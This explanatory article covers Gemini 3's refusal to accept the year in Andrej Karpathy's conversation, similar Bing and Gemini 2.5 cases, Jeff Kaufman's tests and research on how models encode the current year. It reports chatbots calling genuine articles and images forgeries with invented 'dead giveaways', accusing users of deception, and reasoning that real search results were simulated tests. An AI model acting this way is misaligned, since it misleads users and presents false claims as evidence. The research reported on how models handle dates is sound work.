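# Gemini 3's refusal to believe the current date

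## What happened when Gemini 3 was told that the year was 2025?

Gemini 3 is a family of large language models that Google released in November 2025. A large language model is a computer program that writes an answer piece by piece, each time predicting what should come next in the text. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Companies release their models months after the cutoff, and people use them for months or years after that, so a model is nearly always in use later than the period its training data covers.

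The familiar consequence is an outdated answer. A stranger one is date disbelief, in which a model's answer, or the reasoning it writes beforehand, expresses doubt about the current date it has been given. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, call this "date confusion". It became widely known when Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025 in a conversation with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI.

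### The conversation

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, after what Fortune (2025) described as weeks of social media hype. Karpathy had added to the hype by joking that the model could answer questions before anyone asked them and could talk to a cat. He had early access and used the model on 17 November, the day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a long review of the model, reprints the account he then posted on X. In this mostly positive account, Karpathy called Gemini 3 "clearly a tier 1 LLM", warned that companies can game public benchmarks, and advised readers to talk to the model themselves. He described the dispute about the year as his "most amusing interaction".

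Karpathy told Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, but the model did not accept this. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it maintained that the year was still 2024, though Karpathy's own text does not name that year. He wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons" to suspect him of a trick or an elaborate prank.

Karpathy then gave Gemini 3 pictures and articles from what it took to be the future. It called them all fake and accused him of using generative AI to "defeat its challenges". The phrase suggests that the model had asked him for some kind of proof, although he does not describe such a request. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated, listing the "dead giveaways", and made the same argument about thumbnails from Google Image Search, citing tiny details in them.

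In these replies, Gemini 3 named particular features of genuine material as proof of forgery, and every one of those claims was false. A model with no means of checking a picture could instead answer that it cannot tell whether the picture is real. The review that reprints Karpathy's account also cites a related benchmark result. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of correct answers so far, at 53 per cent. But when it did not know the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time and otherwise declined to answer. The rate of wrong answers in such cases was 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 High and 26 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. The benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise a forged picture, so the parallel is at most suggestive.

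The argument ended when Karpathy realised that he had forgotten to switch on the search tool, which lets a model query the live web and read the results. A user or developer has to enable the tool before the model can use it, and the model then handles the searching itself. With the tool on, Gemini 3 searched the web and had, in Karpathy's words, "a shocking realization that I must have been right all along".

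Karpathy posted a screenshot of the reply, and The Hans India quotes from it. "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong," the model wrote. It went back over the articles and images that it had dismissed as fakes, thanked Karpathy for giving it "early access" to reality, and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It said it had made the mistake because its pre-training data, which it also called its "memories", ended in 2024.

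### How a date reaches a language model

Gemini 3 has no internal clock. tianpan.co's *Temporal Context Injection* (2026), a technical blog post, describes a trained model as a function that maps pieces of text to probable next pieces and has no way to query the system it runs on. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists public web documents, code, images, audio and video among the pre-training material for Gemini 3 Pro, the first version Google released. Later stages shape how the model answers. In one of them, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example responses. After training, they freeze the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model does not change as time passes.

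If a user asks such a model for the year and gives no hint, it produces a year that looks plausible given the dates in its training data. One example from tianpan.co is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023. By early 2026 that cutoff was 29 months old, and the model could not detect the gap unless someone told it.

Models still refer to internal clocks. Gemini 2.5, the preceding generation, did so in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum. A user told the model that the date was 3 April 2025, then posted its reasoning trace, the text a model generates before answering, which Google shows to users in summarised form. The trace referred to an "internal clock", and the answer gave the date as 3 April 2024, citing an "internal system clock". The day and month matched what the user had just typed, so the model more likely took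 them from the conversation and the year from its training than read a clock running exactly one year slow.

A model can therefore learn the current date only from its context, which is everything it receives with a request. The context often opens with a system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator puts before the conversation. This text often includes today's date. The user's messages and any attached files come next, along with search results if the search tool is on. A date may appear in any of these parts or in none of them.

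For this reason, the same model may have the right date in one Google product and lack it in another. Google distributes Gemini 3 Pro through the Gemini app, its chat product for the general public, through Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers' own software send requests to the model. In a chat product, the operator prepares the context before the user types anything. As tianpan.co explains, the products that feel up to date run a model with the same cutoff as the API version, but add today's date and sometimes search. Programmers who call the API have to supply the date and any search themselves.

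*Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (2025) describes a test from 6 June 2025, in which its author asked Gemini for the current date through several interfaces. One interface gave the correct date. AI Studio and a Python script that called the API both replied that the model had no built-in clock or live internet access, did not know the date, and could report only its knowledge cutoff. The author then rewrote the script to put the current time into the system instruction, Google's name for the system prompt. The test shows that a model without a date in its context can report that it does not know the date, so the missing date alone does not explain why Gemini 3 insisted in its conversation with Karpathy that the year was 2024.

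On the developer forum, users of Gemini 2.5 had already worked out why the products differ. One reported that the web version of Gemini gave the correct date while AI Studio kept giving May 2024. Another replied that this was to be expected, since models in the Gemini app come with tools, including search, while models in AI Studio have none until the user enables them. A participant in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* disagreed, saying that AI Studio had supplied the current date only days before and that the function had since broken. This is possible, as Google can change what it adds to the context at any time. When a developer asked about the API in *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a user answered that it probably does not. These users' observations carry less weight than a specification from Google would, but they agree with the test of June 2025. They also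 agree with a 2026 report, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, in which Google's coding product invented web links and treated the current year as a future one, while the Gemini app supplied current links that worked.

Giving the model the date does not guarantee that it will accept it. In *Time craziness from the past*, a forum user who got the standard advice to put today's date in the system instruction replied that Gemini still treated the present as a "speculative future" after being given the date. Similarly, in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair reports that the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, the day of Gemini 3's release, and that the model thought this was in the future.

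Karpathy did not name the interface he used. He had to turn on a tool called "Google Search", which fits the forum users' description of AI Studio better than it fits the Gemini app. This inference rests on one detail, though, and people with early access may have used a separate interface.

### The stale prompt and the training cutoff

Karpathy offered a guess at the cause: "I think I was given some earlier version with a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, Gemini 3 had conflicting dates from the operator and the user, and it followed the operator's. If the prompt contained no date, the model had only its training to set against what Karpathy told it. His account does not quote the prompt. The end of the conversation also limits how much a stale prompt can explain, because any old date in it was still there when the model changed its answer, unless switching on the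 search tool also changed the prompt.

Press reports gave a different cause. The Hans India wrote that the model's training data extended only to 2024 and that without the internet it "genuinely believed" it was still in that year. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) also attributed the episode to training data that ended in 2024. Karpathy made no claim about the training data in his written account. The Hans India took the claim from the model's apology.

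Google gives a slightly later date. The November 2025 model card puts Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff at January 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists the same month for gemini-3-pro-preview, the name programmers used to call the model, as does the Google Cloud product documentation, *Gemini 3 Pro*. Google's later summary of its training data also gives January 2025 as the latest date of data collection, and adds that Google may update its models from time to time. Data with that cutoff cover nearly all of 2024 and almost none of 2025, so the newspapers were roughly right about what the model had learned.

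They were less justified in relying on the model for it. A language model has no record of its own training to consult. When it has just read that the year is 2025 and has to account for having denied it, old training data is the obvious explanation to give, since people commonly explain such errors that way. In the same apology, the model also blamed a clock that does not exist. The training-data explanation has to be checked against another source, in this case Google. However, Google's figure describes the model that went on sale. If Karpathy did have an earlier version, its data may have ended at a different point.

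An old training cutoff would explain why the model first assumed the year was 2024, but not why it called a Wikipedia entry a forgery. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since looked for the source of that reaction in how they trained Gemini. The Hans India attributes the episode to the search tool being switched off. Without search, the model could not check the date, but it could still have believed Karpathy.

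The reports also read a lot of emotion into the model's reply. The Hans India saw "utter embarrassment" and "a surprising display of humility" in it. The quoted text shows only that, after a web search, the model wrote that Karpathy had been right and that it had been wrong. The newspaper relied on Karpathy's summary for everything before the search, including the accusations and the "dead giveaways".

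### What one conversation can establish

Karpathy wrote that such unintended moments, when a user is "clearly off the hiking trails and somewhere in the generalization jungle", give the best sense of "model smell". The trails are the situations developers train and test a model for, and generalisation is what the model does outside them. Storyboard18 explains "model smell" by comparison with "code smell", which programmers use for a surface feature of software that is not necessarily an error but hints at a deeper problem. Model smell is then a user's informal impression of how a model tends to behave, formed when the model meets something nobody prepared it for. The remark follows from the warning about benchmarks in the same account, because developers can tune a model towards a published test but are unlikely to have tuned Gemini 3 for an argument about what year it was.

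The episode is weak evidence because it was a single conversation with one user, Karpathy, who did not set out to run an experiment and published no repeat of it under controlled conditions. In his account, he did not specify which version of the model he had, what its system prompt contained, or how he worded his messages. A second conversation with the same opening might also have gone differently, because language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and Google Cloud lists a default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, the midpoint of the permitted range. Once the model had written that Karpathy was trying to trick it, that sentence became part of the context that shaped every later reply.

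Turning on the search tool was the closest thing to an experiment in this story, but it changed several things at once. The model got new information through its own search instead of relying on what the user chose to show it. It may also have received much more information, or material with clearer dates. Karpathy had already shown the model Google Image Search results, which it called fake, but results from the search tool persuaded it. This suggests that how the evidence arrived mattered at least as much as what it contained. However, the two sets of results were different, and the comparison rests on a single case of each.

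A proper test would start many fresh conversations with identical wording and vary one condition at a time. The system prompt could give the right date, an old date or no date, and the same web page could come from either the user or the search tool. The experimenter would count how often the model refused to accept the year. Outsiders can no longer run this test on the launch model through Google Cloud, which lists 26 March 2026 as the preview version's discontinuation date. Storyboard18 reported that users on X replied to Karpathy with their own stories of trying to convince language models of plain facts, such as who held political office.

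## Was it an isolated case?

Users encountered the same behaviour both before and after Karpathy did. The best-known early case involved Microsoft's search engine Bing in February 2023. Most later reports concern Gemini. They consist largely of screenshots, forum posts and one blogger's tests, which can show that a model behaved this way but not how often. Google DeepMind has since measured how often Gemini does this.

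### Bing and the Avatar film

In early 2023, Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot that used technology from OpenAI. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was playing in Blackpool, England. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because its release date, 16 December 2022, was still in the future. It added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

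The chatbot therefore started with the right date but compared it incorrectly with another. It then changed the date to fit the mistake, saying it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* adds that the bot gave the correct date when asked directly. The first wrong answer may have influenced the later ones, because the chatbot had already written that the film was not yet out, which could only be true if the year was 2022.

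The user pointed out that a mobile phone showed 2023. The chatbot suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or that the user had accidentally changed its settings, and according to The Decoder it also suggested a virus. "You have tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me," it then wrote, as quoted by Upworthy. Finally, it recommended that the user apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

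The Bing dispute is close to what Karpathy described, but a missing or outdated date cannot have caused it, because the chatbot had stated the correct date itself.

The evidence is a set of screenshots that Jon Uleis posted on Twitter on 13 February 2023. Silicon Republic cautioned that such conversations were hard to confirm, but noted that several users and news sites had reported similar responses. When Fortune showed Microsoft the replies, a spokesperson did not dispute that the chatbot had written them and said the company expected mistakes during the preview. The screenshots are therefore probably genuine, but they record only one conversation.

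### Gemini 2.5 and the user from the future

The complaints on Google's developer forum go back to April 2025, seven months before Gemini 3. The first post in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* is the best documented, because the user included the model's reasoning as well as its answers. While working on a script with the model, the user noticed that its reasoning described the dates in the script's output as "far in the future" and attributed them to a wrong clock on the user's machine.

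The user asked the model what day it thought it was. The model apologised for calling 3 April 2025 far off and said the date was only about a year away, so it still had the wrong year. When the user then told it that today was 3 April 2025, its reasoning listed possible explanations, none of which was that the user was right. The first, marked as most likely, was a typing error. The user might also sincerely believe that it was 2025, be testing the model, or have a computer with the wrong date.

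Despite this suspicion, the model answered politely, suggesting "a mix-up" and going back to the script. A model can therefore disbelieve what it is told without accusing the user, and a user who saw only the answer would not have known that the model had considered whether this was a test.

Other participants in the thread described similar trouble. One was using Gemini to solve a problem with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. The model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date in the user's environment, and the user looked for that fault before realising the model had the date wrong. Another participant wrote that Gemini 2 models in general either insisted that 2025 was in the future or treated anything newer than their training data as a typo.

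One user in the thread reported that the model objected to the year shown in a security camera picture. The user "played along" and eventually convinced the model that the picture came from someone in the future. From then on, the user said, the model was certain that it was living in April 2024 and receiving information from 2025. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback*, a separate forum post, describes a similar conversation that lasted several days. That model also took its user for a time traveller, and it would not accept that its knowledge came from a dataset ending in 2024. The two accounts are so alike that the same person may have written both.

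Gemini 3 called Karpathy's pictures fake, whereas in these stories the model seems to have accepted the user's information as genuine. Instead of changing its mind about the year, it decided that the user was in a different time. But neither post includes a transcript, and the owner of the security camera had encouraged the idea. Language models readily continue a fiction that a user proposes, so that story is weaker evidence of disbelief than the conversation about the script.

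Google's image model Nano Banana made a related error in September 2025. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it for key events of December 2024, it replied that this date was in the future. The Stanford paper *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites this error beside Karpathy's case as an example of the harm that a wrong idea of the date can do. Nano Banana is another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, as Willison notes in *Nano Banana can be prompt engineered for extremely nuanced AI image generation*, so both cases come from the Gemini family.

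Nano Banana rejected the question's premise that December 2024 had already happened. Nobody had told it the date, so strictly speaking it did not disbelieve one. Willison also pointed out that Google gave June 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff. If that was right, its training data extended well past the month it placed in the future, so this case does not fit the usual explanation that a model's sense of the present stops where its data stops.

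The forum complaints continued into 2026. In the January thread *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, raoul described showing the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date. The model assumed the year was about 2024 and concluded that the log had a bug, much as Gemini 2.5 had done with the script nine months earlier. In *Google AI studio gives wrong date* (2026), another user reported that AI Studio gave the year as 2024. Someone replied that they had "an opposite problem" because, since some version, the prompt had secretly included information about the "here and now", which they wanted to remove. If that is correct, a missing date may not explain every complaint about AI Studio.

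It is hard to tell from the forum how many people were affected. The page for Ryankk's thread, *It should be 2025*, lists several related discussions that were active between June 2025 and January 2026, including one in Spanish whose title translates as "Google AI Studio tells me I am in the future". None of them had more than 365 views. People who got a correct date had no reason to post, and many who got a wrong one probably corrected it and carried on.

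### Plain errors about the calendar

News reports about AI systems getting the year wrong often describe a simpler fault, in which the system is mistaken but does not reject what the user has told it or accuse anyone of deception.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, also got the year wrong in May 2025. According to Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025), a Reddit user asked whether it was 2025, and the summary gave the year as 2024, though the day and month were correct. The site's journalists repeated the search and got the wrong year too. For the question "What year is it?", Google displayed "2025" without an AI summary. Two days after the article appeared, Google said it was working on an update, and the summary then gave the correct year.

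In April, Gemini 2.5 had also given its user the right day and month but the year 2024. The two errors may have a common cause. But the person searching had only asked a question, so there was no statement for the system to reject.

In January 2026, AI Overviews gave wrong answers to the question of whether 2027 was next year. Mint, an Indian newspaper, received the answer that next year was 2026 because the current year was 2025, which was correct arithmetic from an outdated year. The technology site Futurism received an answer that correctly gave the current year as 2026 but miscounted from there. It put 2027 two years away, with 2028 as next year and 2027 after it.

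Futurism put the same question to other companies' models. The free version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, said that 2027 was not next year and then corrected itself. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly began with "No", gave the date as 15 January 2026, and said in the same sentence that next year would be 2027. It then acknowledged the contradiction. A model that generates its answer piece by piece can output "No" before it has worked out which year comes next.

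The Bing dispute also began with this kind of mistake, when the chatbot placed February 2023 before December 2022. ChatGPT and Claude withdrew their mistakes within a few lines, but Bing's chatbot defended its own and ended up disputing what year it was.

Gemini 3 answered Futurism's question correctly, and Mint found no such error in AI Mode, a Google search feature that ran on Gemini 3. Gemini 3 had argued with Karpathy about the date less than two months earlier, so a model that can count years can evidently still doubt which year it is in. The jokes about AI Overviews in January 2026 are therefore little evidence of whether Google had fixed the problem Karpathy found.

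### Gemini 3 with the search tool on

Jeff Kaufman's February 2026 blog post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, suggests that search was a less reliable remedy than the end of Karpathy's conversation implied. Kaufman used several AI models at work and found that Gemini 3 Pro often made strange errors. The most common was difficulty accepting that the world had changed since its training. He had search switched on, and in at least one of his examples, according to the model's reasoning, the prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026. He then compared the model's answers with its reasoning traces.

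He first asked who led the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had treated the search results as suspect. They had dates from 2026 and referred to a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which the model wrote "screams alternate reality or satire to me". One of the sources it found suspicious was the US Space Force website.

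When Kaufman asked which language models were at the frontier, the model called GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 "speculative" in its trace, though both existed. It took their appearance in the search results as a sign that the results were full of hypothetical scenarios, and considered how these "fictional projections" might affect people's expectations about AI.

The third example shows most clearly how the model handled a date it had been given. Kaufman asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. The model found reports that Kirk, a conservative activist, had been assassinated in 2025. It concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing its ability to treat information about the future as real. The date in the prompt could have settled the matter, but the model took it as further evidence of a test.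 It then planned to answer as if the information were true, adding a disclaimer only if necessary.

In the last example, Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The model considered that he might want predictions or fiction, that a system clock might be wrong, or that it might be a future model with future data. It finally assumed that he wanted a "future forecast" presented as current news, and noted that it should write about the date as though it were the present.

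Kaufman found that the model nearly always arrived at a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on what it took to be a complicated hypothetical. Search had therefore given the model the information it needed to answer without removing its doubt. Gemini 3 may also have still doubted the date when it told Karpathy that he had been right about everything, since his account does not include the reasoning that came before that reply.

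Kaufman's post is better evidence than most of the forum complaints, since it gives each question and quotes the reasoning. He also wrote that the Department of War question was the first he thought of trying for the post, which makes it less likely that he had to search hard for examples. Still, he selected four conversations and did not count how many others went normally. All four questions concerned recent developments, which are the most likely to conflict with a model's old training data. The reasoning traces he quotes are also summaries, so a phrase such as "alternate reality" may not come from the original reasoning.

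Alice Blair had also reported, in November 2025, that the model kept doubting the date after being given it, so the blogger's experience is less likely to be the result of an unusual setup. Neither report involves a Gemini model released in 2026, and the forum posts from January 2026 complain about AI Studio without saying which model the user had selected. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether Google's newer models still behave like this.

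### Models from other companies

Date disbelief looks like a Gemini problem partly because of where and when the reports appeared. Google's developer forum collects complaints about Google's products, and Karpathy's post gave people a reason to look for the behaviour in Gemini. Kaufman's experience is more informative because he used Gemini, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for the same kind of work and described this trouble only with Gemini.

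The clearest case involving OpenAI's technology is the Bing conversation, which is more than three years old. ChatGPT's answer in Futurism's test was only a calendar mistake. There is even less evidence for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini* claims that Grok had made the same mistake as AI Overviews, which was also about the calendar, but it offers little support for the claim.

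Claude's calendar mistake is also not a sign of disbelief. There is indirect evidence, though, that Anthropic has considered the risk of such disbelief. In August 2026, Willison (2026) published a passage from a Claude system prompt about events that June, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls and later restored it. According to the passage, these events came after Claude's training data ended, and Claude confirms them if asked and "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Anthropic may have written this because Claude had denied such events in testing, or only as a precaution.

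Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford made a more systematic comparison using two families of models whose parameters anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They put a year in each model's system prompt and then asked it for the current year in ten different ways. They repeated this for every year from 1900 to 2250 and recorded how often the average of the model's answers, rounded to a whole year, matched the year in the prompt.

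The three larger Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, matched the year they were given every time. The two smaller ones did so in 57 and 34.5 per cent of cases. Among the Gemma models, the one with 12 billion parameters matched the year in 98.6 per cent of cases, but the largest, with 27 billion, did so in only 29.6 per cent. The two smallest Gemma models scored 28.8 and 23.1 per cent. At similar sizes, Qwen usually repeated the given year more reliably than Gemma, though the 12-billion-parameter Gemma was an exception.

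A low score on this test could mean that the model rejected the date, overlooked it or misunderstood the question, so the results do not show that Google's models are more sceptical about dates. One stray year could also turn a success into a failure, because the researchers averaged ten answers. Nearly all the years they supplied were false, so a high score shows that a model follows its system prompt, and answering "1900" did not show good judgement about evidence.

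In an informal comparison that one user posted online, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models expressed disbelief about dates, but not much more than a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. The user gave no figures. If the result holds up, Google's models are not the only ones that tend to doubt the date, though the most striking examples come from Gemini.

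## How does a language model come to hold a year at all?

A language model with no date in its context can still produce a year, which has to come from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who compared Gemma and Qwen, found in an August 2026 study that a model has two current years, one implied by the verb tenses it prefers and one it states when asked what year it is. Pre-training produces the first, supervised fine-tuning largely determines the second, and changing one usually doesn't change the other.

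### The year in the verb tenses

People write "In 1960 there was" and "In 2060 there will be". A model that learns to predict such sentences also learns which years go with the past tense. To measure this, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the words "In [year] there" for different years and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and grouped "is", "are" and "will" as present or future because English often uses the present tense for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every model in the main test, these five words together had more than 90 per cent of the probability on average for the years from 1950 to 2050.

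A model's associative year is the smallest year y in the tested range for which p(past | y) < p(present or future | y), meaning that the model is more likely to follow the year with a present- or future-tense verb than with a past-tense one. If the associative year is 2022, the model is more likely to continue "In 2021 there" with "was", but "In 2022 there" with "is", "are" or "will".

The main test covered 13 base models, which have completed pre-training but none of the later stages. Their training data ended between September 2020 and December 2023. The associative year differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was a year too late in one, and was one or two years too early in eight. One of those eight, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, had data up to December 2023 but an associative year of 2022. Five of the 13 models share the September 2020 cutoff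 and another five share December 2023, so the test covered fewer cutoff dates than models.

The researchers also added a month to the prompt, which reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo2-7B, for which the method gave January 2029, five years after its data ended.

The exact wording made little difference: the same shift from past to present tense appeared with six other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically", and with sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in [year]". The shift did not appear when the opening named an event instead of a year. The researchers tried 29 such openings, including "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026, on four models with data up to 2023. All four preferred the past tense for both past and future events.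 The associative year is therefore tied to the written number of a year, and is weak evidence of which events a model treats as having happened.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its OLMo2 family of models, so the researchers could look there for the source of the associative year. They counted how often each year occurred with each tense in the data, without using a language model. A strict count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and a looser one included any sentence with both the year and one of the five verbs.

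OLMo2 is pre-trained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality collection. In the web text, the strict count gave an associative year of 2020 and the looser count gave 2017. In the smaller collection, they gave 2024 and 2023. The models' present year moved later with the data, from 2021 to 2023 for OLMo2-1B (about one billion parameters) and from 2022 to 2024 for OLMo2-7B. A model can thus learn a present year from ordinary grammar, even if no sentence in its data states the current year.

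The researchers also looked for this information inside OLMo2-7B. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. In the list for the year, they found a single direction that controlled the tense. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the predicted tense usually changed to match the first year. With a random direction, the model gave the expected tense in only 14 per cent of cases, all of them cases where the tense should have stayed the same. This resembles how models retrieve a fact about a person or place, with the year as the subject and the tense as the fact.

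### The year a model states

The declarative year is the average of a model's answers when it is asked directly for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." Base models continue text and do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them unfinished passages such as "Today, the year is".

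After pre-training, OLMo2-1B had a declarative year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten differently worded prompts, although its data ran to 2023 and its associative year was already 2023. OLMo2-7B was more consistent, with a declarative year of 2016 and a spread of 3.8 years. Both models gave the years they produced an average probability of only about 6 per cent.

After supervised fine-tuning, however, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60 per cent for the smaller model and 52.5 per cent for the larger. Later stages of training had little further effect. Part of the improvement may come from the test itself, since the researchers gave the fine-tuned models instructions and the base models unfinished passages. But this difference in prompts cannot explain why the answer settled on 2023.

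Fine-tuning could have helped by teaching the model to answer questions, or by showing it examples that contained recent years. To test which, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo2-1B with altered data. They first removed every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 per cent of the examples and no recent years. The resulting model answered 2021 to nine of the ten prompts and gave no year for the other, whereas a control model with unaltered data gave 2023. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers agree, but on an earlier year than the control model's.

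The researchers then kept all the examples but shifted the four-digit numbers in them by a fixed amount, producing eight models with different target years. The model trained with 200 added gave the year as 2223, and the one trained with 35 subtracted gave 1988. Seven of the eight models gave their target year, and the eighth was off by one year. In OLMo2-1B, the dates in the example responses therefore determine which year the model gives, even if they contradict all of its pre-training data.

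The two years also appear to depend on different parts of the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues switched off small groups of layers in OLMo2-7B while it processed questions such as "What is the current year?" and "What is the date today?" The parts that mattered most varied with the wording of the question, whereas the tense always depended on the position of the year. This method could miss a mechanism spread across many layers, so the stated year may still have a common source.

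### Attempts to change the year

The simplest way to update a model's year is to put the current one in the system prompt, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with Gemma and Qwen. They ran the same test, with 351 target years, on two versions of OLMo2-1B, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" throughout.

The ordinary version gave the target year in 50.7 per cent of cases and was off by 6.82 years on average. The version with dated prompts gave it in 94.6 per cent and was off by less than half a year on average. The date sentence in its training prompts had always contained 2023, but this version had still learned to take the year from that sentence.

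The verb tenses hardly changed. The associative year matched the target in 1.4 per cent of cases for the ordinary version and 1.7 per cent for the other. It stayed between 2019 and 2030 even when the prompt gave a year in the distant past or future. So a small model can give 1950 as the current year and still be more likely to use the past tense for 2010.

In most of the other models, too, the stated year matched the prompt more often than the tenses did:

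| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Associative year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

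The largest Qwen model did best, adjusting its tenses in just over half of the cases. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Qwen3.5 2B adjusted its tenses in more than a third of cases and Qwen3.5 9B almost never did. The prompt commonly changed the stated year more easily than the tenses, but in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B it changed the tenses more often.

Changing the years in the fine-tuning data also had a limited effect on the tenses. The models with target years of 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017 all had an associative year of 2020. The tenses shifted more when the target was in the near future. The associative year was 2029 for a target of 2029, 2040 for 2041 and 2050 for 2058, but only 2022 for a target of 2223. The results for 2041 and 2058 are also doubtful, because those two models' tense preferences across the whole range of years fitted the target worse than those of any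 of the other six.

Finally, the researchers used weight editing, which alters selected parameters directly instead of retraining the model. An edit aimed at the stated year changed that year to the target in all eight cases, but the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the tenses brought the associative year within six years of every target, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. None of the methods reliably changed both years.

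A date in the prompt can also change how often a model claims to know something, with little effect on its accuracy. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict past American economic figures, such as the inflation rate for a given month. The models had to choose a value and say whether they already knew the outcome. OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to know it in 39 per cent of its answers. When the researchers told it to assume a date just before the month in question, this fell to 1 per cent, while its accuracy went from 76 to 75 per cent. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know the outcome more often after the same instruction, also with almost no change in accuracy.

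These experiments do not explain why Gemini 3 argued with Karpathy. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested Gemma models, which are much smaller relatives of Gemini 3, but not Gemini 3 itself. Their test measures which verb tense is likely to follow "In 2025 there", not whether a model would call a newspaper article a forgery or accuse its user of a trick.

Qwen3.5 4B stated the year in the prompt every time, but its verb tenses almost never matched that year. An old associative year is therefore not enough to make a model contradict the date it has been given. In Jeff Kaufman's conversations with Gemini 3, the model similarly accepted the date in its answers but doubted it in its reasoning. However, it expressed that doubt in explicit arguments about simulations and tests, which nobody has traced to verb tenses. Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini's own training are more direct evidence.

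### Why a model may misjudge its own cutoff

To infer that the present is later than its training data, a model needs information about when that data ended. Ordinary pre-training text cannot provide this, because people wrote it before the model existed. The developer can state the cutoff in the fine-tuning examples or the system prompt. If the developer doesn't, the model can only estimate the cutoff from how much it has learned about each period.

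Such an estimate will tend to be too early, because people keep writing about a month for years after it ends. News reports come first, followed by analyses, court cases, encyclopaedia entries and anniversary articles. If a model's data ends in January 2025, that data includes three years of writing about January 2022 but only a few weeks of writing about December 2024. The last months before the cutoff are therefore thinly covered, even if just as much happened in them.

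OLMo2's training data shows a large lag of this kind. Its pre-training data ran to 2023, but when van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In [year]", the most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. The models' factual answers lagged too. The researchers asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. PyeongChang, the 2018 host, would be an outdated answer, because Beijing hosted the Games in 2022. The base models gave an answer that was correct at the cutoff 4 per cent of the time and one that had been correct earlier 81 per cent of the time. The rest of their answers were made up. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54 per cent of the questions, and the answers they did give were closer to the cutoff.

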